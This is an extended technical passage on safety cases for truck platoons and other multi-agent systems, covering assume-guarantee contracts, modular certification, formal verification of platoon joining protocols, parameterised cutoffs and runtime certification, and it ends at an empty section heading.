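The leader's guarantee satisfies the follower's assumption about braking at 6 m/s², but only part of its assumption about the message. The leader sends the message within 0.02 seconds and the follower must receive it within 0.05, which leaves 0.03 seconds for the radio channel, which neither truck controls. The contract for the pair therefore keeps the radio delay as an assumption. It guarantees that the trucks do not collide if the road is dry, nothing solid is ahead, and messages take at most 0.03 seconds to arrive.

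Refinement determines which trucks may replace the leader. A truck that never slows faster than 5.5 m/s² and whose contract has the same assumptions can do so without new analysis of the follower, but one that can brake at 7 m/s² cannot. In the three-truck example, the rear truck depended on the vehicle ahead braking at no more than 6.0 m/s². A written contract would have excluded the front truck, which braked at 7.0 m/s², from taking the middle truck's place.

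The contracts in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) leave a system's internal state out of their guarantees, so they contain little information about a truck's design, and quite different designs can satisfy the same contract. Standard optimisation software can check contracts that consist of linear inequalities, and the paper does this for a leader and a follower that must keep a set headway. Sharf and colleagues extend the check to whole networks, where the computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of components.

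Engineers can also work backwards from the group's contract to find what a missing member must guarantee. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) does this for a supervisor that sends speed commands to an existing vehicle. The vehicle may exceed a command by up to $\epsilon$, so the supervisor must command a speed correspondingly lower than the one that would use up the safe distance in one time step. It must also repeatedly command forward progress when there is no warning. Otherwise, it could satisfy the contract by never letting the vehicle move.

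### When each guarantee rests on the other

The leader's contract assumes nothing about the follower, so the argument runs in one direction. In many groups, though, the members' contracts depend on each other. Suppose two warehouse robots from different makers share a junction, and each maker guarantees that its robot does not enter while the other is inside. Neither maker can guarantee this unconditionally, because a robot may roll into the junction if another robot pushes it. Each maker therefore assumes that the other robot follows the same rule, which makes the reasoning look circular.

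It is nevertheless sound if the contracts treat time carefully. Suppose they divide time into short steps and allow robot A to enter only on odd steps and robot B only on even ones. Otherwise, both could enter an empty junction together without breaking the rule as worded. Each robot then guarantees to keep the rule through any given step if the other has kept it up to the previous step.

Induction over time shows that two robots that satisfy their contracts never break the rule. If one did, there would be a first step in which it happened. Both robots would have kept the rule until then, so the offender's assumption would have been true and its guarantee would still have applied. Breaking the rule at that step would violate its contract, so there can be no first violation, and a junction that starts empty never contains both robots.

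The same reasoning fails for "I will clear the junction eventually if you will". Both robots may stop at the edge and wait forever. Robot A has then kept its contract, because its assumption that B will clear the junction is false. The same is true of B. There is no first violation, because at any moment a waiting robot might still move later.

Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, gave a proof method for processes that communicate only by messages. It specifies each process with a pair of assertions, an assumption and a guarantee. The guarantee must hold up to the present step if the assumption has held up to the preceding one. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, proved a general composition theorem and showed its limits with two programs that keep copying each other's variable. Both variables start at 0. Each program guarantees that its own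 variable stays 0 if the other's does, and both variables do stay 0. Each program also guarantees that its variable will eventually be 1 if the other's will, but neither variable ever becomes 1.

A safety property can become false only at a definite moment, while a liveness property states that something will eventually happen. Circular reasoning works most easily when the assumptions are safety properties. Abadi and Lamport also require a guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption. Their earlier form of contract, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", allowed a system to break its guarantee first and be excused because its surroundings later broke the assumption.

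A deadline turns the requirement that the robots clear the junction into a safety property. If each must clear it within ten seconds unless the other has already broken its contract, a robot still waiting at ten seconds has broken its own, because the other could not have broken its contract any earlier. A maker could honestly accept such a contract only if its robot moves without waiting for the other to go first. Giving one robot priority is simpler. For longer queues, one can use the techniques in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982), which are like those used to prove that a program finishes. For example, one can show that the number of robots ahead keeps falling until it reaches zero.

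Kanno and colleagues study contracts without the extra step. They prove that such contracts divide a group's goal correctly if and only if each member's goal fits what its neighbours assume about it and the assumptions do not form a loop.

Their result also affects who should sign a contract. Suppose each follower in a platoon of four trucks relies on the leader and on the truck directly ahead. There is no loop, because every truck relies only on trucks in front. But if one haulier owns trucks 1 and 4, another owns trucks 2 and 3, and each signs a single contract for both its trucks, the contracts form a loop. The first haulier relies on truck 3, which is ahead of truck 4, and the second relies on truck 1. If truck 3 misbehaves, the first haulier's joint contract excuses truck 1 as well as truck 4, although truck 1 never depended on truck 3. Separate contracts for each truck avoid this problem.

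Some specialists doubt that dividing a proof by member is worth the trouble. Lamport's *Composition* calls the method a way to make proofs harder. Someone who has every member's design may well do better to analyse the group directly. But rival truck makers do not have each other's designs, so the harder proof may be the only one available to them.

### Contracts in certification

According to Rushby's *Composition of Critical Properties*, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers other components only as part of one of these. In an earlier report, *Modular Certification* (2001), he asked whether a supplier could certify a component once and reuse the result in several aircraft.

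His first answer was no, and his example was Concorde's tyres. In normal operation a tyre affects the aircraft through contact with the wheel and through its heat after take-off. A disintegrating tyre can also pierce a fuel tank in the wing. No specification of the normal connection between tyre and aircraft would include that hazard, which might not exist on a different aircraft.

Rushby thought modular certification was feasible in a narrower case, that of software components sharing an aircraft's computers. The architecture has to partition the components so that a faulty one cannot corrupt another's memory or block its messages. Contracts then have to cover abnormal as well as normal behaviour. He arranges guarantees in levels, with level 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for worse failures. For example, a component must deliver level 2 or better if its own faults are no worse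 than level 2 and every component it deals with delivers level 2 or better. This rule prevents a domino effect, in which A's failure degrades B, which then makes A worse.

He also advises against letting one component control another's progress. If the receiver has failed, a sender that waits for an acknowledgement may wait forever, much like the robots at the junction.

Carmakers already use a form of modular assurance. Under ISO 26262, a supplier may develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed for an assumed vehicle before it has a customer. *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems* (Warg and Skoglund, 2019) uses the example of a satellite positioning unit that gives a motorway autopilot the car's position. The supplier writes a safety case for the unit, and the carmaker must then show that the supplier's assumptions fit the actual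 car.

Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, set out what such a module must list: the claims it supports, its evidence, its context, the claims it needs other modules to support, and anything it borrows from other named modules. The modules' claims must match, and their evidence and context must also be consistent. Suppose the follower's module needs the claim that the leader never brakes harder than 6 m/s², and the leader's module supplies it. If the leader's maker measured this on worn tyres while the follower's module allows new ones, the argument fails even though the claims match.

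*Interlocking Safety Cases for Unmanned Autonomous Systems in Shared Airspaces* pairs a safety case for the airspace infrastructure, which states the assumptions made about every drone, with a separate safety case for each drone to show that it meets them. Hunter, Gohar and colleagues (2025), in *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces*, aim to automate part of this process by tailoring the safety claims to each drone requesting entry.

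Security has to be part of the same argument, since an attacker can make a contract's assumption false. The autopilot in Warg and Skoglund's example may switch on only on certified roads. A forged satellite signal could make the car appear to be on such a road when it is somewhere else, so the safety goal depends on the security goal of protecting against forged positions. Warg and Skoglund keep separate arguments for safety and security and add modules for the points where they affect each other. Updates sent by radio are one such point, because they are needed to close newly discovered security holes, but there must also be assurance that no update disables a brake.

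### When the radio link fails

A platoon cannot simply switch off when something breaks, because its vehicles are moving close together. In *Assuring Degradation Cascades of Car Platoons via Contracts*, Sljivo, Gallina and Kaiser give each mode of operation its own contracts. A "degradation cascade" is the ordered list of modes a car falls through as failures accumulate.

A strong contract applies in every mode. It assumes that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s² and that a healthy car can brake at 5 m/s² or more. It guarantees that the gap always exceeds 2 metres under automatic control. Weak contracts add the conditions for each mode.

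| Mode | Source of information | Gap | Time to recognise braking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Radio from the leader and the car ahead | over 20 m | 30 ms |
| Cooperative cruise control | Radio from the car ahead | over 30 m | 60 ms |
| Adaptive cruise control | The car's own distance sensor | Larger, no figure given | No figure given |
| Waiting for takeover | The driver, after a prompt | – | – |
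| Failed | None; the car slows to a standstill | – | – |

Suppose a platoon is travelling at 75 km/h when one car's links begin to fail.

When everything works, the car is 20 metres behind the one ahead. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and this one at only 5 m/s², the gap shrinks by 16.9 metres according to the following-distance formula, leaving about 3 metres.

If the link to the leader fails, the car switches to cooperative cruise control within 10 milliseconds. It may now take 60 milliseconds to recognise braking, which uses another 0.6 metres of the gap, but it can still stop with about 2.5 metres to spare. However, the new mode guarantees a gap of more than 30 metres, and the car is only 20 metres behind, so taken literally, it breaks its new contract at once. If it decelerates at no more than 0.5 m/s², the limit that ENSEMBLE set for opening gaps, it needs about 9 seconds to gain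 the missing 10 metres.

If the link to the car ahead also fails, the car again has 10 milliseconds to change mode, this time to adaptive cruise control. Its sensor can detect braking only from the shrinking gap. If it responded in 1.7 seconds, the shortest time in the AstaZero test, it would need a gap of about 54 metres. When both links fail together, the gap is still 20 metres, and the car needs about 16 seconds to widen it. If the car ahead brakes fully as that period begins, the two collide at a relative speed of about 55 km/h. A separate emergency braking system could respond much sooner, but the published contracts do not include one.

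When the distance sensor fails, the car asks its driver to take over, and slows to a standstill if the driver does not respond in time. Under one contract, however, a car whose sensor fails during cooperative cruise control switches to adaptive cruise control, which needs that sensor, so the car would have to change mode again immediately.

Sljivo and colleagues recognise that the time spent opening the gap is hazardous, and want its frequency and duration compared with the acceptable rate of hazards. Suppose, as invented figures, that both links fail together once in 100 hours, each failure leaves the car exposed for 16 seconds, and the car ahead brakes fully once in 1,000 hours. If the failures and the braking are independent, the car ahead brakes fully during an exposure about once in 22 million hours. But if one link failure in a thousand comes from a fault that also makes the car ahead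 brake, such as a loss of electrical power, this happens about once in 100,000 hours, even though the contracts are the same.

The failure must also stop spreading. If a car's radio fails completely, the car behind it also loses a link and drops to a lower mode. By Rushby's rule, the failure should spread no further. But if the first car had to wait for the car behind to confirm before opening its own gap, each failure could make the other worse.

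The researchers checked their guarantees by simulation but did not prove them, and they tried the approach on one-eighth-scale model cars. They also left out the effect on cars further back when one car brakes sharply to avoid a collision.

### Interactions outside the contracts

A contract covers only the interactions that somebody wrote down. Trucks in a platoon also share a road surface, a radio channel and often a brake supplier. In *Modular Certification Research Activities*, Rushby distinguishes harm through shared resources, bad messages, and physical coupling of the things the software controls. Partitioning can largely prevent harm through shared resources inside a computer, and contracts deal with bad messages. For physical coupling, he sees no alternative to analysing the whole system.

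Two sound contracts can fail when trucks share a radio channel. Suppose each truck's messages occupy 1% of the channel's time. Tests with two trucks would find hardly any delay, but a hundred trucks in range at a busy interchange would fill the channel. The contract between leader and follower does not cover the other 98 trucks. ENSEMBLE's radio began to degrade in a stress test with only eight trucks.

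Once engineers know about such an interaction, they can often cover it in the contracts. A road operator could guarantee a limit on the number of platoons in range, which would support the assumption that messages arrive within 0.03 seconds. Interactions that nobody has noticed are harder to handle. The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, and Ariane 5's greater horizontal speed caused an arithmetic overflow in the unit. The backup unit had already failed for the same reason. In Rushby's account, the designers had failed to properly record the assumptions that speed would stay within a maximum and that a unit would report failure only because of a random hardware fault.

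Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, conclude that contracts for reusable parts are guesses about what future users will need. Their example is software that estimates how much fuel is in a tank. The software looks harmless by itself, but a wrong estimate can cause a crash if the driver runs out of fuel in a heavy vehicle that becomes uncontrollable when the engine stops. They argue that no formal analysis or careful listing can show that a contract's assumptions are complete, so engineers must repeat the safety analysis in the real setting.

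Given this objection, a regulator cannot approve a platoon merely by matching contracts. Contracts are still valuable once analysts have examined the whole group and found the interactions. The contracts then specify who is responsible for each interaction and which changes require a new analysis.

### The cost of worst-case guarantees

A guarantee that covers every permitted truck has to allow for the worst one. With the general braking limits used earlier for RSS, 8 m/s² for the truck ahead and 5 m/s² for the follower, the gap at 80 km/h was about 21 metres, twice what the leader and follower above need. Kanno and colleagues write that each part of any divided system must treat the others' behaviour as uncertain, and that dividing the system more finely adds more caution. With enough caution, the gaps would be too large for driving in a platoon to be worthwhile.

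Contracts with limits set for individual trucks would shorten the gap, if someone could reliably measure those trucks' brakes. Trucks from a single maker could also have one joint contract, based on knowledge the maker need not share with rivals, as long as this does not create a loop.

*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) allows guarantees that hold with a stated probability. Suppose 98% of trucks never brake harder than 7 m/s². A follower that ignores the other 2% can drive about 16 metres behind instead of 21, but if it is behind one of those harder-braking trucks, it is too close for the whole journey. If the 98% instead referred to emergency stops by any one truck, the risk would be spread over all journeys. The contract therefore has to state whether the percentage counts trucks or stops.

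## Proving that members decide correctly

The third premise of the safety case is that each member does what its contract requires. Some of these duties depend on hardware, and physical tests are the natural evidence for those. Others depend on decisions, such as when a vehicle may move into a gap or hand its steering to a computer. Tests cover decisions poorly because messages and sensor readings can arrive in so many orders. Formal verification can cover every order by proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, meets a precisely stated requirement.

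### Model checking and theorem proving

A model checker checks whether a system meets a requirement by working through every state the system can reach from its starting state. If a state breaks the requirement, the tool lists the steps that led there, and engineers can replay the failure. The search runs without human guidance, but the number of states tends to grow exponentially with the size of the system, so a system described by thirty yes-or-no variables can have more than a billion states.

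A theorem prover checks that every line of a proof follows from earlier lines. It can handle infinitely many states, such as every possible speed and distance, because the proof uses symbols instead of particular values. A person usually has to supply the main idea, which is often an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. In the proof for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the invariant was that the rear vehicle has room to stop.

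### How the platoon's software decides

Kamali and colleagues applied model checking to the joining procedure from the hazard analysis, in which the leader has vehicle X open a gap of about 17 metres before a driver moves into it. After the lane change, the new vehicle's software switches on automatic speed control and brings the vehicle closer to the one ahead. Once the distance is less than 20 metres, the software switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader, which tells X to close up to the normal gap of about 5 metres.

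To leave the platoon, a vehicle requests the leader's permission and waits for it. It then widens its gap to the maximum, returns speed and steering to the driver, changes lane and reports that it has left. If one vehicle left while the vehicle behind it was opening a gap for a newcomer, the two gaps would merge into a very long one, and the platoon might close it while the newcomer was moving in. The leader therefore handles one request at a time.

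The program that makes these decisions uses beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "the leader has agreed". A goal is a state the program tries to bring about. A plan lists the actions for a goal and the beliefs that must be present or absent before the plan can start. For example, one plan applies when the vehicle has the goal of joining and believes that the leader has agreed, but does not yet believe that it has changed lane. The program then keeps speed and steering under manual control, calls for the lane change and waits. If the leader withdraws its agreement halfway, an earlier plan applies again and the vehicle sends a new request.

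These programs record the reasons for each decision, which can matter for approval. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. It may have stored the wrong limit, or it may have judged that speeding was the only way to avoid an accident, and a regulator would want to know which.

Conventional controllers, not the decision program, do the braking and steering. A separate program translates the controllers' measurements into beliefs, for example by turning a stream of distances into "close enough to the vehicle ahead".

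### One tool for the code, another for the timing

Kamali and colleagues needed two model checkers. AJPF can check the actual decision program, including its beliefs and goals, but it cannot handle time and is too slow for a whole platoon. Uppaal is fast and handles time well, but it can only check timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks, and not the program itself.

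They used AJPF on one vehicle's program, with two small models standing in for the radio and for the vehicle's responses. In simplified notation, one requirement is

$$\Box\big(G\,\textit{join} \;\rightarrow\; (\neg D\,\textit{change lane}\;\; W\;\; B\,\textit{agreement})\big).$$

The symbol $\Box$ means "always", $G$ "has the goal", $D$ "does", $B$ "believes" and $W$ "unless". A vehicle that has the goal of joining therefore never starts to change lanes unless it believes that the leader has agreed.

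For brevity, the paper writes most of its requirements in a simpler form, such as "if the agreement never comes, the vehicle never changes lane". A vehicle that changed lane one second before the agreement arrived would not violate this requirement. The check still catches that mistake if the modelled leader can always withhold its agreement, so a reviewer should confirm this.

The program has 28 possible beliefs, which could combine in 268 million ways. In the modelled environment, AJPF found only 1,396 reachable states. The check took about 20 minutes, although some properties took 12 hours.

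The researchers then simplified this result for Uppaal. They removed everything internal to the program, kept 22 items that describe its inputs and outputs, and merged equivalent states, leaving 34. They turned these by hand into a timed automaton with 29 locations. They combined copies of it into a model of a leader and three other vehicles, in which opening a gap takes 5 to 15 seconds and changing lanes takes 15 to 25. Uppaal checked each property of this platoon in under 3 seconds, partly because the leader handles only one request at a time.

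| Checked on | Property |
|---|---|
| One vehicle's code | Without the leader's agreement, the vehicle never starts to change lane. |
| One vehicle's code | It never switches to automatic speed control unless it believes it has changed lane. |
| One vehicle's code | It never switches to automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead. |
| One vehicle's code | If it asks to join and agreement eventually comes, it eventually starts to change lane. |
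| Timed model of the platoon | When a vehicle has the leader's agreement, vehicle X has already opened the gap. |
| Timed model of the platoon | After the join, X closes up again. |
| Timed model of the platoon | A join takes 50 to 90 seconds and a departure 30 to 50. |

The paper does not explain why the last row differs from the sum of the durations listed for the separate steps, which is 30 to 70 seconds for a join and 20 to 40 seconds for a departure. Either the model contains further delays or some of the figures are wrong.

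### Combining the two results

A safety case needs both sets of properties to hold for the same platoon. Take two vehicles, and write $V_1$ and $V_2$ for the models of their controls and surroundings, $A_1$ and $A_2$ for their decision programs, and $R$ for the radio. $V'$ and $R'$ are versions of these models without time limits, and $A'$ is a program stripped of its beliefs. The sign $\parallel$ means "running together with" and $\models$ means "satisfies". Kamali and colleagues prove that if

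$$V_1' \parallel A_1 \parallel R' \models \varphi_a, \qquad V_2' \parallel A_2 \parallel R' \models \varphi_a,$$

$$V_1 \parallel A_1' \parallel R \parallel A_2' \parallel V_2 \models \varphi_t,$$

then the complete system $V_1 \parallel A_1 \parallel R \parallel A_2 \parallel V_2$ satisfies both the belief requirements $\varphi_a$ and the timing requirements $\varphi_t$.

The proof works because removing a time limit can only add behaviours. A message that had to arrive within three seconds may now arrive at any time. A requirement that holds for every behaviour in this larger set therefore holds for the original ones. A reported violation may be a false alarm, because the time limit might rule out the behaviour that caused it.

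The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- each belief requirement concerns one vehicle only;
- no requirement mixes belief with time, as in "within five seconds the vehicle believes that the gap is open";
- the programs decide so quickly that their computing time does not matter;
- the stripped program sends and receives messages in the same patterns as the real one;
- the models of the vehicle and the radio include everything that the real ones can do.

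The fourth assumption depends on the accuracy of the conversion by hand. The fifth was false in the first attempt by Kamali and colleagues, who had modelled a vehicle in which every requested lane change succeeded. AJPF therefore found no fault, although the program had no plan for a driver who failed to change lane. They discovered the fault when they ran the program in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and then corrected both the model and the program.

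### What remains unproved

The researchers did not verify perception or the controllers that steer and keep distance, relying on ordinary engineering analysis for the controllers. The requirements concern what the vehicle believes, so a vehicle whose sensor has locked on to a car in the next lane may believe it is close enough, switch on automatic steering, and still satisfy every property in the table.

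The proofs assume a reliable radio. Kamali and colleagues reason that a platoon with a bad link should dissolve, but the verified program has no procedure for dissolving the platoon or for tolerating a short delay. After both procedures were added, AJPF could no longer verify any property. The proofs therefore cover normal operation but not the degraded modes, where a wrong decision is especially dangerous.

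The verification also does not show that a 17-metre gap is enough. Uppaal checks only that X has reported opening the gap, so the result would be the same for any width. A car 4.5 metres long would have about 6 metres of space at each end, but a 16.5-metre articulated lorry would have 25 centimetres. The timed property applies when the new vehicle is ready to change lane, and does not require the gap to stay open until the vehicle has finished. The gap closing too early was one of the hazards in the earlier STPA table.

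Other platoon protocols need their own proofs. In *Formal verification of the on-the-fly vehicle platooning protocol*, Mallozzi and Sciancalepore used timed automata to check a protocol in which the vehicles negotiate who leads.

### A proof for any number of cars

The Uppaal results apply to a leader and three other vehicles. Engineers can add vehicles to the model, but each length needs a new check, and no series of checks covers every length.

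Theorem proving can remove that limit. Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, begin with two cars in a straight lane. Every car can brake at some rate between $b$ and $B$, accelerates at no more than $A$, and revises its decision at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. A follower at position $x_f$ with speed $v_f$ may choose any acceleration as long as

$$x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b} + \Big(\frac{A}{b}+1\Big)\Big(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon v_f\Big) < x_\ell + \frac{v_\ell^2}{2B},$$

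where $x_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ are the position and speed of the car ahead. Otherwise it must brake at $b$ or harder. The long term is the extra distance it needs if it accelerates fully until its next decision. Rearranged, the condition gives exactly the RSS following distance, which Mobileye published six years later.

The invariant is the same inequality without its long term. It means that the follower would stop behind the car ahead if both braked now, even if the follower had the weakest permitted brakes and the car ahead had the strongest. Loos and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that the control rule preserves this invariant.

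For longer lines, suppose car $i$ follows car $j$, which follows car $k$. Since $b$ is no greater than $B$,

$$x_i + \frac{v_i^2}{2b} < x_j + \frac{v_j^2}{2B} \le x_j + \frac{v_j^2}{2b} < x_k + \frac{v_k^2}{2B}.$$

Car $i$ is therefore also safe behind car $k$, so car $j$ can leave without endangering anyone. Car $i$ may then close the gap, but only to a distance that is safe behind a car braking at $B$.

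Loos and colleagues next let cars enter the lane, provided each entering car is at a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. They treat a lane change as an entry into the new lane, a period in both lanes and an exit from the old one. The final theorem covers any number of cars and lanes, with any number of lane changes at once. *SPLAT! How to Avoid Bugs while Driving on the Highway* describes this as the first mechanised verification of cruise control on a highway with an arbitrary number of cars.

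Like RSS, the proof assumes that every car follows the rule and has exact data. It also assumes that each car correctly identifies the car directly ahead and that a chosen acceleration takes effect immediately, whereas real brakes take time to build up force. Because the rule requires the full RSS distance, it does not cover a platoon driving 5 metres apart.

The required distance also depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) studied how long a car should wait for a radio update. A longer wait makes the message more likely to arrive but lowers the acceleration that is safe in the meantime. At 80 km/h, with $A$ at 1 m/s² and $b$ at 5 m/s², raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds adds about 11 metres to the required distance.

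The proof by Loos and colleagues covers motion and any number of cars, but it applies to an idealised controller. In the platoon study, Kamali and colleagues checked the program that runs on the vehicles, but only for a fixed number of vehicles, and they did not cover their motion. A safety case for a real platoon would need both kinds of evidence about the same software.

### When a small group can stand for a large one

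Loos and colleagues had to find their invariant themselves. Such proofs cannot be fully automated. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every program the members might run, whether a requirement holds for every number of members. Roughly, each extra member can act as one more piece of memory, so a growing group can imitate any computer program. Deciding whether a group of some size reaches a bad state then amounts to deciding whether that program halts, which no algorithm can always do.

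The result still allows proofs for particular systems and algorithms for restricted classes of systems. In *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for a "cutoff", a number $c$ such that if a requirement holds for a group of $c$ members, it also holds for every larger group.

Their example has any number of trains on circular tracks that share a tunnel. Each train is waiting (W), in the tunnel (T) or away (A), in that order and then waiting again. The signal is green or red. A train can enter only on green, which turns the signal red, and its exit turns the signal green again. With two trains the system can reach eight states:

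| Signal | Train 1 and train 2 |
|---|---|
| Green | WW, WA, AW, AA |
| Red | TW, TA, WT, AT |

The two trains are never in the tunnel together, which implies that no two trains out of 50 ever are. If two of the 50 did meet in the tunnel, we could take the first time this happened and delete every step made by the other 48. Each visit those 48 made to the tunnel began and ended with a green signal, so the remaining steps would form a possible history of two trains alone. That history would end with both trains in the tunnel, but the table contains no such state.

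Kouvaros and Lomuscio turn this idea into a condition that a computer can check with a single train. Whenever the train is ready for an action that involves the signal, possibly after some moves of its own, the signal must be ready for it too. If the condition holds, the cutoff is two or the number of trains the requirement mentions, whichever is larger.

A system of $n$ trains has $2^{n-1}(n+2)$ states, or about 36 billion billion for 60 trains. The researchers' model checker took 22 minutes to check 60 trains and did not finish checking 80 within an hour. Checking the condition and then the two-train system took less than a tenth of a second, and the result covers any number of trains.

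Kouvaros and Lomuscio show that some systems have no cutoff. Their example works like a door that lets one robot through each time another robot parks for good. The number of times the door can open depends on the size of the fleet, so for any proposed cutoff, some requirement holds at that size but fails with one more robot.

Later work covers more kinds of systems. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) gives cutoff procedures for three classes of systems whose members have different roles. *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2015), a thesis, shows that an algorithm can always answer the verification question for one restricted class. For the general class of systems whose members act one at a time, it offers a procedure that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. *Parameterised Verification of Infinite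 State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) allows variables with infinitely many values. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the approach to members that contain neural networks.

The platoon's joining procedure resembles the tunnel in that the leader returns to an idle state after each request. A similar argument might therefore cover platoons of any length, though nobody seems to have published one. The difficulty is that vehicles in a platoon have an order and the leader addresses them individually, whereas much of the theory, including the results Esparza surveys in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, concerns members without identities.

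### From a proof to a safety case

A proof supports a claim in a safety case only if its formal requirement means the same as that claim. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet turn written standards into specifications that a verification tool can use. People have to translate the requirements and may get them wrong.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates most of the steps between writing a requirement and adding evidence to a safety case. An engineer enters each requirement in a sentence template, such as "When … occurs, … shall also be seen". The system turns the sentence into a formal statement and checks it against a model of the robot's software, using the model checker FDR, the probabilistic model checker PRISM or the theorem prover Isabelle. It then inserts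 the result in the safety case as evidence for a claim such as "Requirement R1 is implemented". When the software model changes, the system can repeat the process automatically.

Their running example, a robot that searches for dangerous gas, shows how much depends on the sentence the engineer enters. Requirement R1 is that the robot drop a flag if it detects a dangerous gas. The formal version is that the flag signal follows whenever this part of the software receives a "stop" signal. Proving this does not establish that the sensor detects the gas or that another part of the software sends "stop". Requirement R2 is that the robot record an obstacle's location within one time unit. The formal version is that the software takes an odometer reading within that time. An odometer measures distance travelled, so one reading does not give a location unless the route is also known. A reviewer who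 saw only the claim and the word "verified" would miss both differences.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) addresses what happens to the evidence after approval. Its example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store, slowing down above one dose rate and stopping to await recovery above a higher one. A plug-in rewrites the relevant part of the safety case whenever PRISM's results change, but engineers still have to link FDR's results by hand.

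The researchers also propose labelling each claim with its assumptions, the monitor that checks them, and the estimated cost of producing new evidence. If a monitor found that an assumption was false, the system would reopen the claim. After a software update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use costs and risks to decide which to re-prove first. So far the researchers have implemented the design stage but not the monitoring or update stages.

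Such a system would suit groups well because their members and software change so often. But Abeywickrama and colleagues demonstrate theirs on a single robot, and Yan and colleagues' examples, which include a mail-delivery robot and a high-voltage controller, are also single machines. A group would need labels that work across companies. If one truck maker changed how its vehicles answer a join request, other makers would have to reopen the claims in their trucks' safety cases that depend on that answer.

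### The objection that a proof concerns a model

A proof about a model may establish little about the real machine. Kamali and colleagues accept this point: "Necessarily, real systems cannot be formally verified." This objection has three common replies.

One approach is to check the real program, as the AJPF study did. The code that AJPF examined also drove the simulated cars and some outdoor rovers, so there was no separate design model that could differ from the program and hide a mistake in its decisions. Yan and colleagues verify a model of the software, so a safety case that used their method would also have to show that the finished program matches the model. Checking the real program still requires a model of its surroundings, and the lane-change fault was hidden in that model.

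Physical tests and simulation have both found such errors where the proofs missed them, though neither can show that none remain. In the space-debris project, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. The lane-change fault had already appeared in simulation.

The remaining option is to monitor the proof's assumptions while the system operates. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe earlier work in which engineers write an assumption once and use it both in the model check and as a monitor. This keeps the check and the monitor consistent, but it works only for assumptions that somebody has written down. The engineers who modelled a lane change as always succeeding would probably not have thought to monitor for a failed one.

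Together these replies justify the claim that, in the modelled surroundings, this version of the program never makes the listed mistakes in its decisions, but they do not show that the platoon is safe. Testing alone could not establish that claim about decisions, and having it lets engineers concentrate their tests on sensors, brakes, radio and drivers.

A monitor also has to act fast enough. If a vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the one 5 metres behind keeps its speed because the radio has failed, they collide after 1.3 seconds. The follower has to notice the lost messages and begin braking well before then.

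## Certificates completed while the system runs

The fourth premise of the safety case is that its assumptions hold in operation, and that someone or something checks them. Engineers can check some assumptions before a group sets off, such as those about the condition of a truck's brakes. Others depend on which machines are in the group, which may be unknown until they meet.

Some balers can steer the tractor that pulls them and control its speed, and manufacturers analyse each pairing of tractor and baler before approving it. Twenty tractor models and 30 baler models make 600 pairs, but a platoon of four trucks drawn from 20 models can be lined up in 160,000 ways, before counting differences in software, load or weather. If assessors assumed the worst case for every truck, the trucks would have to drive much further apart. Assessors can instead approve the rules in advance and let the machines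 supply the missing information when they meet.

### Moving part of certification into operation

Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, raised what he called a provocative possibility. Methods that engineers normally use to analyse a design before approval would run during operation, and certification would happen "just-in-time". A year later, in *Runtime Certification* (2008), he was more cautious and wanted checks in operation to supplement the usual evidence without replacing it. He writes a claim in a safety case as a theorem:

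$$A_1,\dots,A_n,\,S \;\vdash\; R.$$

If the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ are true, the system $S$ meets the requirement $R$. Existing tools can generate a monitor from a formal statement of the assumptions. In the contract between two trucks, for example, the follower assumes that braking messages arrive within 0.05 seconds and that the leader never slows faster than 6 m/s². A computer can time messages throughout the journey, but it can't observe the leader's braking limit until the leader brakes fully, and then it is too late to widen the gap.

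Rushby also recommends monitoring the safety claims for the whole system rather than the detailed requirements for each piece of software. Certified aircraft software nearly always meets its detailed requirements, so serious faults tend to lie in the requirements themselves. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, with the one that appeared healthier in charge, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. The backup systems stayed off because the computers had not both reported failure.

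Monitoring the computers' detailed requirements would not have revealed the problem, but checking that the pumps ran at least once an hour could have. The check needs a deadline because no monitor can detect a violation of "the pumps will eventually run".

### Conditional safety certificates

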